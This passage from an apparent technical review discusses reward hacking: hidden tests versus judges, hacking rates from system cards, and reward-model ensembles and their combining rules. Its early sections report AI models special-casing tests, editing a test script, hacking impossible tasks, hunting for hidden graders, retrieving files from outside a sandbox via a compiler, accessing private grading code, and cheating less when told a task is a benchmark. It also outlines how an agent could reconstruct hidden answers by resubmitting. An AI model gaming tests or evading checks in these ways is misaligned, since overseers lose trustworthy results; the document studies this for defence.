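Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is much more effective than hidden tests. That is probably right for short contest programs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the error counts, because there were only 12 real cases to find. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only what some detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would count as legitimate. GPT-5 was also grading its own work in Codex, and judges tend to be lenient with models that resemble them. Gabor and colleagues note that others have found judges much less accurate on larger codebases.

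Hidden tests remain useful because they take little compute and because comments in the code cannot affect their results. On unambiguous problems, they also caught every hardcoded solution that had passed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues suggest running them first in large studies to reduce the number of calls to the judge.

### Gaps that both sets of tests share

A short calculation shows why heuristics get through when lookup tables don't. If a program gives the right output on a fraction c of the inputs from which the tests are drawn, it passes k independent hidden tests with probability

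c^k

A lookup table fails on almost all new inputs, so one or two hidden tests are enough to catch it. A shortcut that works on half of the inputs passes ten hidden tests 0.1% of the time. But one that works on 95% of inputs passes all ten 60% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take 59 hidden tests.

More tests of the same kind don't help with inputs that the suite never covers. *EvilGenie* splits each suite at random, so its visible and hidden tests have the same gaps, much as two reward models trained on halves of one dataset learn the same labelers' biases. The visible and hidden tests can also share mistakes. On the ambiguous problems, each of the three agents had one hack that passed all the hidden tests.

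A better set of hidden tests would come from a different source than the visible tests and use inputs chosen to break likely shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues propose asking an advanced model to write a more comprehensive suite, though they haven't tested this. The hidden tests would also need checking, since a wrong expected output makes a correct program look like a hack.

### A separately computed true reward

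The same separation works outside programming if researchers plant the flaw in the grader, because they then know what it should have rewarded. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) did this in three environments that don't involve code. They kept the policy's weights fixed and had a frontier model repeatedly rewrite the policy's instructions to raise the proxy score. They computed a "true reward" separately and never optimized for it.

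One environment uses multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy score rewards the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always requires the correct answer, so the answer key is as exact a check as a hidden test. Suppose a policy knows the answer to 80% of the questions. If it ignores the hints, its true reward is 0.80 and its proxy score is about 0.40. If it follows every hint, its proxy score rises to 0.90 and its true reward falls to 0.40.

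The other two environments have no answer key, so the true reward depends on language model judges. In one, the policy has to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in its own chain. The proxy judge reads the whole response, so the policy can gain by mentioning no faults. Half of the true reward comes from a judge that gets the chain with all commentary removed, and half from a judge that looks for genuine self-criticism. The judges for both rewards came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so they may well share errors, but the true reward is harder to game because the commentary can't influence the chain's grade.

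Optimizing the instructions for the proxy score generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. The optimized instructions often described the hack in plain language. When another model deleted those parts, the true reward rose but the proxy score fell, so the edit would have looked like a mistake if judged by the proxy score alone.

Biddulph and Carroll call a behavior reward hacking only if it raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. By that definition, Gemini CLI's edit to the test script wouldn't count, because its program was correct. Whether to count such cases depends on whether the developer cares only about the finished program or also about what the agent does along the way.

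### Hacking rates in system cards

AI companies publish some hacking rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues quote hidden-test results from Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on coding tasks chosen because models are likely to hack them. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

It is unclear whether these are percentages of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. The difference can be large: in *EvilGenie*, Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one in 4.2% of all its submissions, or 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. A third of these failures were honest attempts, so neither figure is strictly a hacking rate.

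More recent figures come from other methods. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, another Claude model screened training episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated in this way and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The screening wouldn't cover a program that only special-cases the visible tests, so 0.06% can't be compared with the 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

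Another method uses tasks that have no honest solution. Any pass must then be a hack, which removes the problem of honest failures. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when its instructions discouraged hacking. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates are much higher than those on ordinary tasks, as the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* would lead one to expect. They show what a model does when it is stuck, but are weak evidence of how often it cheats on work it can do.

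A measured rate of reward hacking can also depend on whether the model treats the task as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an informal study from November, put Claude models in environments with a tempting shortcut. In one of them, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low rate on a recognizable test may not carry over to ordinary use.

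### Keeping the grader out of reach

Hidden tests only work if the model can't read them. A model that can read them can special-case them too, and the hidden score then rises along with the visible one, as it would if the code had really improved. To prevent this, Gabor and colleagues wrote the hidden tests to a file only after the agent had finished.

Leaving the tests out of the prompt is weak protection by itself. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model referred to a grader in most of the long coding episodes, even though the prompts hadn't described one. The classifier for attempts to find outside answers flagged roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model in Anthropic's comparison. Some of these attempts may have been harmless, since whether such a search is wrong often depends on the context. Still, a developer should assume that a capable agent will look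 for the tests.

Models can often get at hidden tests indirectly. If the solution runs in the same Python process as the tests, it may be able to replace the function that checks it. During external testing of Fable 5.1, a partner confined the model to a sandbox (an isolated environment) but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox when it was compiled. Any hidden tests stored among those files would have been exposed. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and the partner has fixed the flaw.

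Checking an environment with an older model can give false confidence. Anthropic tested its computer-use training environments for reward-hacking flaws, but partly with weaker models that couldn't find them. It later found that about half of the environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and it temporarily removed those from future training. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI retrieved private grading code that they weren't supposed to be able to access.

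The safest arrangement is to copy only the finished program to a separate machine and run the hidden tests there. Even then, the score can leak information. An agent that can resubmit without limit and gets the hidden score each time can change one output at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and work out the expected answers without opening the test file.

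## How reward-model ensembles are built and their scores combined

Each reward model in an ensemble (a member) scores every answer, and the policy trains on the combined score. Because the reward includes several models' scores, an ensemble can prevent some reward hacking, unlike a held-out judge or a hidden test.

We can split each member's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared error + the member's own error

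The shared error is the error that all members make on the same answer. If the members' individual errors are independent, averaging k members divides the variance of those errors by k but does not reduce the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for a policy optimized against the average. If the members are right on average, the gap between the policy's quality and the best attainable shrinks roughly like 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many members. If they share a bias, adding members only brings the policy closer to what the biased average rewards.

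### Where the members' differences come from

The way to get different ensemble members that takes the least compute is to change the random seed for fine-tuning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings, varying only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

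Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on one dataset, and the ten still gave widely varying scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from arbitrary zero points, explained below, rather than from real disagreement.

Members can also learn from different data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random, separately for each member. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter of the full dataset. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were still too similar, since all started from the same pretrained language model. Coste and colleagues instead trained every member on all the data, because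 reward models trained on less data do worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues removed this common origin. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers.

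Ensemble members from different model families also differ in architecture and pretraining data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined four judges: the policy, which started as Qwen3-4B-Base, and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each judge gave a probability of "Yes" to a question about the answer, and the reward was the average of the log probabilities.

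Averaging logarithms is more cautious than averaging probabilities. If three judges give an answer 0.9 and one gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. An answer that all four judges rate at 0.6 would therefore rank below this one if the probabilities are averaged, but above it if the logarithms are.

### Rules for combining the scores

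Let m be the mean of the members' scores for one answer and s their standard deviation:

s = √(average of (score − m)²)

The standard deviation of the members' scores measures how much the members disagree. Suppose five members score three answers to the earlier question about cooked rice.

- An honest answer gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0.
- A bad answer that fools one member gets 5.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
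- A bad answer that fools every member gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0.

| Rule | Combined score | Honest answer | Fools one member | Fools every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Median | Middle score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − s | 0.94 | −0.70 | 1.94 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | m − 0.5 × s² | 1.00 | −0.61 | 2.00 |

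The mean ranks the answer that fools one member above the honest one, because a single 5.0 outweighs four low scores. The other four rules rank the honest answer higher. Every rule ranks the answer that fools all five members highest. Its scores are indistinguishable from those of a better answer, so a different formula wouldn't help.

Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the variance rule "uncertainty-weighted optimization". In best-of-n, they multiplied the variance by 0.5. Even a small penalty can be enough. In this example, subtracting more than 0.11 standard deviations puts the honest answer ahead of the one that fools a single member.

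A cautious rule can also reject good answers. If an excellent answer gets 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 from four members but 0.2 from a fifth that scores it wrongly, the minimum ranks it below the honest answer in the table, while the other four rules rank it above. The minimum also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

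The variance rule depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide every score in the example by ten, the means shrink tenfold but the variances shrink a hundredfold. With the same multiple of 0.5, the answer that fools one member now gets 0.102 and the honest one 0.100, so the ranking reverses. A developer therefore has to tune the multiple again for each new set of reward models. The standard-deviation rule doesn't have this problem, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

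Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, their cautious version of the reward is

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

This approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is near zero. In between, it is roughly the variance rule, m − s²/(2β). A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further, so it makes sense that the formula then gives more conservative scores. With β = 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in most of their main PPO runs, the answer that one member scores too highly gets a combined score of 0.12, almost the same as the lowest score any member gives it.

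A multiple of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, at which the full formula gives that answer 0.46 and the variance rule gives it −0.61. The variance rule is a poor approximation here because it penalizes one very high score as heavily as one very low score. In the full formula, the 5.0 has little effect and the result depends mainly on the four low scores.

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement differently. They leave the mean score alone and replace the fixed strength of the KL penalty with the variance:

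reward = m − s² × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

Under this formula, the penalty for tripling an answer's probability is 3.98 points for the answer that fools one member, but only 0.004 points for the answer that fools all five. The formula therefore does almost nothing to discourage an error that every member makes, so it seems wise to keep some ordinary KL penalty as well.

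### Giving the scores a common zero

All of these rules except the mean require a score of 1.0 to stand for the same level of quality in every member. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ between prompts as well as between members.

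Suppose the first member's scores for the rice question are all six points lower. Its scores for the three answers are then −5.0, −1.0 and −4.0, and its preferences are the same as before. But the lowest score in the ensemble now always comes from this member, so the minimum ranks the answer that fools it highest. Disagreement becomes misleading too, because the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 2.40 for the honest answer and falls from 1.90 to 0.51 for the answer that fools one member. The median can go wrong in the same way, because if the members' constants are far apart, it is always the score of whichever member lies in the middle. Only the mean keeps its ranking, because every answer's mean falls by the same 1.2 points.

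Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point by adding a penalty to the training loss. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

loss = −log P(the labeler's choice) + η × (r(A) + r(B))²

where r is the reward model's score and η is a small positive number. If a member scores the two answers 7 and 5, the sum is 12 and the squared term is 144. Lowering both scores by 6 gives 1 and −1, which reduces that term to zero and keeps the two-point lead. Each member therefore learns to center its scores for a prompt near zero.

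A large η would distort the rankings. If A beat B and B beat C, then making the two scores in each pair sum to zero would give A and C the same score, although the labels imply that A is better.

Subtracting each member's overall average, as Bai and colleagues did to compare their curves, doesn't solve the problem because it removes only one constant per model, while the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually consistent, don't need the correction because the labels set the zero point of the scores.

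The penalty also doesn't put the members' scores on the same scale, so a member whose scores are spread twice as widely has twice the influence on the mean. A simple remedy is to divide each member's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of answers.

### Members that share most of a network

Scoring every answer with five separate reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of scoring it with one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare the number of parameters in three designs. Let M be the parameters in the body of the language model, L those in the final scoring layer, and A those in a small add-on called an adapter. An ensemble of k members then has

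- k × (M + L) parameters if the members are separate models
- M + k × L if they share a body and have separate final layers, or heads
- M + k × L + k × A if each member also has its own adapter.

A head for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 parameters, so five heads on a shared body add almost nothing to the 7 billion, whereas five separate models have 35 billion. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three heads on a shared body and used the lowest of their scores. The resulting policies got gold scores similar to those of policies trained against three separate models.

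Ensemble members that share a body can differ only in how their heads weigh the features the body extracts from an answer. If the body represents a true statistic and an invented one in the same way, each head gives the two answers the same score, so disagreement between heads cannot distinguish them.

Adapters allow somewhat larger differences between ensemble members. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own adapters and head on the same frozen body.

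Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone didn't work well, because the body had never learned to predict rewards. They first trained the whole body with several heads on one set of comparisons, then froze it and trained the adapters on another. This improves accuracy, but any error the body learns in the first stage can affect every member. With three members, the LoRA ensemble did about as well in best-of-n as three separate models. After PPO, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, compared with 4.20 ± 0.10 for separate heads. These ranges overlap, so the evidence that adapters beat heads is weak. They couldn't run PPO with three separate models because that required loading all three at once.

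Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too alike for their disagreement to be very informative. They added a term to training that rewards adapters for pointing in different directions. It stacks one of the two thin matrices from each member into a larger matrix and computes

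diversity = (sum of singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of several independent directions. In the simplest case, two members each contribute one row of length 1, and the diversity is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

With Llama 2 7B, a five-member ensemble trained this way reached 72.0% accuracy on human preferences, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned reward model. Training changed only 1.25% of the parameters, though computing the singular values takes extra time. The method makes the adapters' weights different but doesn't guarantee different judgments, since two adapters with different weights can both give higher scores to long answers.

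### Merging the members into one model

Another way to save memory is to train several reward models and average their weights. In Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, the result is a single reward model that costs no more to run than any of the originals:

merged weights = (weights of model 1 + … + weights of model k) / k

WARM can average the weights of its reward models because they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Their weights stay close enough that the average is at least as accurate as one would expect from the originals, whereas averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds or from different families, which are the two strongest sources of diversity. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that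 training switches off at random), and started some members from earlier checkpoints.

Averaging reward models' weights, as WARM does, also has a different effect from averaging their scores. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that if each training run learns a feature with probability p, the feature has a weight of p in the averaged scores and p² in the merged model. In the merged model, a feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.81, and one that 10% learn has a weight of 0.01. Merging therefore suppresses quirks of individual runs, including what they memorized from wrong labels. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each member relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too.

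WARM, which merges reward models by averaging their weights, was tested on Reddit summaries. A policy trained against six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Merging ten delayed the policy's eventual decline but didn't raise its peak performance. With two members, WARM also did better than averaging scores, but larger ensembles of separate models were too expensive to test. PaLM-L, a Google language model, judged the comparisons and had also labeled the reward models' training data. The win rate is therefore good evidence that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences more reliably, but it doesn't show whether those preferences were biased.

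Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of one model instead of several complete models. They start from a fine-tuned language model and replace its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with eight copies called experts. One expert is always active and has a weight of 0.75. For each token, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 0.25. After training on preference data, the researchers merge the experts into a single layer:

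merged layer = 0.75 × shared expert + weighted sum of the other seven

The seven weights add up to 0.25. They start at about 0.036 each, and the researchers tune them on 1,000 comparisons from the training set.

With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the six-expert version reached 57.6% accuracy on helpfulness comparisons. Averaging the scores of an ensemble gave 55.0%. An ordinary reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, so the improvement over it is hard to interpret.

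Fu and Xue also trained policies against each reward model and had GPT-4.1 nano compare their answers.

| UMM-RM version | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts | One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Six experts | Ensemble, mean score | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Four experts | Ensemble, mean score | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |

The merged model seems clearly better than the ordinary reward model, but its advantage over an ensemble is small and depends on the number of active experts. Its gold scores still fell after peaking, though they stayed well above the ordinary model's. The gold judge learned from the same preference data as the training judges, so this test may miss errors that come from the data. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from diversity, since one expert makes up three quarters of each merged layer. Fu and Xue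 call the merged model an approximation inspired by ensembles, not an exact ensemble.

### What each construction costs

The table uses the same symbols as before, with k members.

| Construction | Training | Parameters needed for scoring | Passes through the network per answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | k full fine-tunings | k × (M + L) | k | Available |
| Separate pretraining | k pretraining runs and k fine-tunings | k × (M + L) | k | Available, with more varied members |
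| Shared body, separate heads | One fine-tuning | M + k × L | 1 | Limited by the shared features |
| LoRA ensemble | k small fine-tunings, sometimes after a full one | M + k × L + k × A | k | Limited by the shared body |
| WARM | k full fine-tunings | M + L | 1 | None |
| UMM-RM | One longer run, then merging | M + L | 1 | None |

LoRA ensembles save much more memory than computation. For five members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, weights stored at two bytes each take about 14 gigabytes, compared with 70 for five separate models. But each member's adapters change the activations, so every member still needs its own pass through the network.

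Fu and Xue timed several constructions with TinyLlama, scoring 32 answers at a time on one graphics processor.

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Four separate models | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 0.91 seconds |
| UMM-RM | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

Running the four separate models on four processors would remove most of the delay but would not reduce the total computation. For large models, separate pretraining takes by far the most compute of any option. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could study such ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

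A merged model produces only one score per answer, so it gives no measure of disagreement to inspect or penalize. A developer who uses WARM can keep the original members on disk and have each score a few hundred answers at every checkpoint. The developer can then monitor disagreement with little extra compute, while the merged model supplies the reward.

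## How well ensembles have worked in experiments

Two studies from 2023 tested whether ensembles stop overoptimization, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles practically eliminate it, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Both studies are partly out of date, because their largest training judges had 3 billion parameters and many developers now use prompted language models as judges. The reasons for the conflict still matter because they help identify which errors an ensemble can correct.

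### Five reward models and a synthetic judge

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 gold-judge experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the gold judge's labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

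The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats). With reward models of 44 million parameters, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores led to no overoptimization, whether the labels were clean or noisy (some flipped). Taking the mean also avoided overoptimization with clean labels, but with noisy ones the gold score eventually fell. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

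These percentages probably make the improvement look larger than it is, because a percentage change in a reward model's score depends on where its zero point is. In the same noisy experiment, the answer chosen by the ensemble's minimum score beat the one chosen by a single reward model on 58.3% of prompts. The single models also varied a lot. The one with the worst loss on test comparisons wasn't overoptimized, while others with better losses were. Part of an ensemble's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess which single model is safe.

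Declines in the gold score were harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. Combining them with a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with almost no loss of quality, even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), which kept the policy so close to its starting point that its final gold score was much lower.

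The table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's policy beat a single reward model's policy according to the gold judge. All of these runs used noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Optimization | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million parameters | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
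| 1.3 billion parameters | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The standard deviations are about one point for best-of-n and three to four for PPO. With the smallest reward models, PPO on the ensemble's mean reward was no better than PPO on a single model's reward.

A likely reason is that training on the mean of noisy reward models led the policy toward answers that only some members overrated, which a variance penalty discourages. The variance of the members' scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but it rose by only about 20% with the penalty. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

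The sample answers are less reassuring than the curves. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but repeatedly called it a "major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. This is only one example, but the gold judge is also a reward model, and a good gold score doesn't guarantee correct facts.

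### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two tasks, Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. For a third task, news summaries, the reward measured factual consistency with the article. Each ensemble combined five of the 25 reward models for its task and size. These five either shared a pretraining seed or each had a different one.

The models had similar test accuracy but scored optimized answers differently. The researchers had each model pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries and then had the other models score its choice.

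| Size of each reward model | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million parameters | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion parameters | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the chosen summaries much lower than the model that picked them did. When the models shared a pretraining seed, the gap was only 27% to 47% as large. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, as in the other study, therefore misses more than half of the overrating that separate pretraining would expose.

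The researchers judged the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. The next table shows how often this model scored the ensemble's choice above an answer from the starting policy. The ensemble's members had 3 billion parameters each, and it chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the same comparisons on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

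| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining helped under every rule, and the plain mean did best in all four columns. The cautious rules did slightly better only on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models.

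Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. The table below gives T5-XXL's average score for Reddit summaries after training at three strengths of the KL penalty. All the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Training judge | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 220 million parameters | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five models, shared pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
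| Five models, separate pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One model, 770 million parameters | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One model, 3 billion parameters | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

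A weaker penalty allows more optimization, so a score that falls from left to right is a sign of overoptimization. With 770 million parameters, the last reduction in the penalty lowered the score for the single model and for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but raised it for the ensemble with separate pretraining. With the smallest reward models, all three scores fell, and the single model and the ensemble with shared pretraining finished below the score of about −0.96 that a policy got with a very strong penalty (β = 0.5). With the largest reward models, none of the scores fell, and both kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

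Subtracting the standard deviation didn't reliably help. On dialogue with the smallest reward models and separate pretraining, it gave a score of 0.64 at β = 0.025, compared with 1.22 for the mean alone.

A second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model that hadn't been trained on the preference data, also rated policies trained with ensembles above those trained with single reward models. But its ratings showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's did, presumably because T5-XXL shared some of the training judges' errors. Even with the largest reward models, PaLM 2's preference for the trained policies weakened as they moved further from the initial policy.

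### Errors that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the answers had changed, using policies trained either on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models or on one of those models alone.

- **Dialogue.** The share of replies in a list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%.
- **Reddit summaries.** The average length doubled, and so did the amount of text the summaries had in common with the original post.
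- **News summaries.** Training for factual consistency made the summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article.

Policies trained on individual members mostly developed the same habits, so combining the members gave little protection. Lists were a partial exception, since only three of the five individual policies reached about 50%. The mean was the only combining rule for which the researchers tracked these habits, so a more cautious rule might have limited the lists.

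On news summaries, ensembles of either kind were only slightly better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a reward for factual consistency alone leads every model to the same simple strategy of writing less.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Coste and colleagues mainly asked whether the gold score falls. By that standard, the ensembles with separate pretraining and at least 770 million parameters per member also avoided overoptimization on Reddit summaries when T5-XXL was the judge. But a rising gold score can't rule out reward hacking, because a policy can gain part of its score from needless length while its answers still improve overall.

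The labels are probably another reason. In the synthetic experiment, the same gold judge labeled the data and evaluated the results, so any bias in the judge counted as quality. The remaining errors came from flipped labels and from imperfect imitation of the gold judge. Randomly flipped labels favor no particular kind of answer, so a reward model can only memorize them case by case. Models with different seeds may well memorize them differently, and an ensemble reduces errors that differ between its members.

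Human labels can contain consistent preferences that every ensemble member learns, whatever its random seed. In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more of the post, and training then greatly exaggerated both.

However, biased labels can't explain everything. T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it should have had much the same bias, yet its scores still fell for some ensembles whose members shared pretraining. Lists were also about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons hadn't simply trained the reward models to score lists highly. The models seem to have made similar errors on replies unlike those in their training data.

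In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable a reward model was on answers unlike its training data. They collected the answers a policy wrote during training and sorted them by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. They then paired each answer with one from the starting policy and checked whether the reward model agreed with a gold judge about which was better. It agreed 75.91% of the time when every token was plausible and 58.10% of the time otherwise, and answers with implausible tokens became more common during training. The experiment used a single reward model, so it doesn't show that several would make the same mistake, but it does show how little the preference data constrains scores for such answers.

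The amount of optimization may also have mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed penalty, and they point out that the other study tracked scores during training, when a policy may not yet have fully exploited its reward. The size of the reward models is a less likely explanation, because cautious ensembles worked in the synthetic experiment even when their members were very small. Neither study compared human and synthetic labels with everything else held fixed, so how much each difference contributed is unclear.

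### All 31 combinations of five judges

Comparing one ensemble with one single judge can be misleading, since the ensemble may contain better judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, avoided this by testing all 31 combinations of five judges, from each judge alone to all five together. In their audit, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each combination of judges picked the answer it scored highest for each problem. The true metric was an exact check of the final answer.

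With 32 candidates, the full set of judges picked a correct answer more often than the average single judge, by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). Overstatement, the amount by which the selected answer's score exceeded its real quality after correcting for each prompt's overall level, fell by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The evidence that ensembles reduce overstatement is strong, but the improvement in the answers they choose is only just statistically significant.

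An ensemble can make scores more accurate without changing which answer ranks first. Suppose a single judge gives a wrong answer 0.9 and a correct one 0.6, while an ensemble gives them 0.7 and 0.6. The ensemble reduces the wrong answer's inflated score by 0.2 but still ranks it first.

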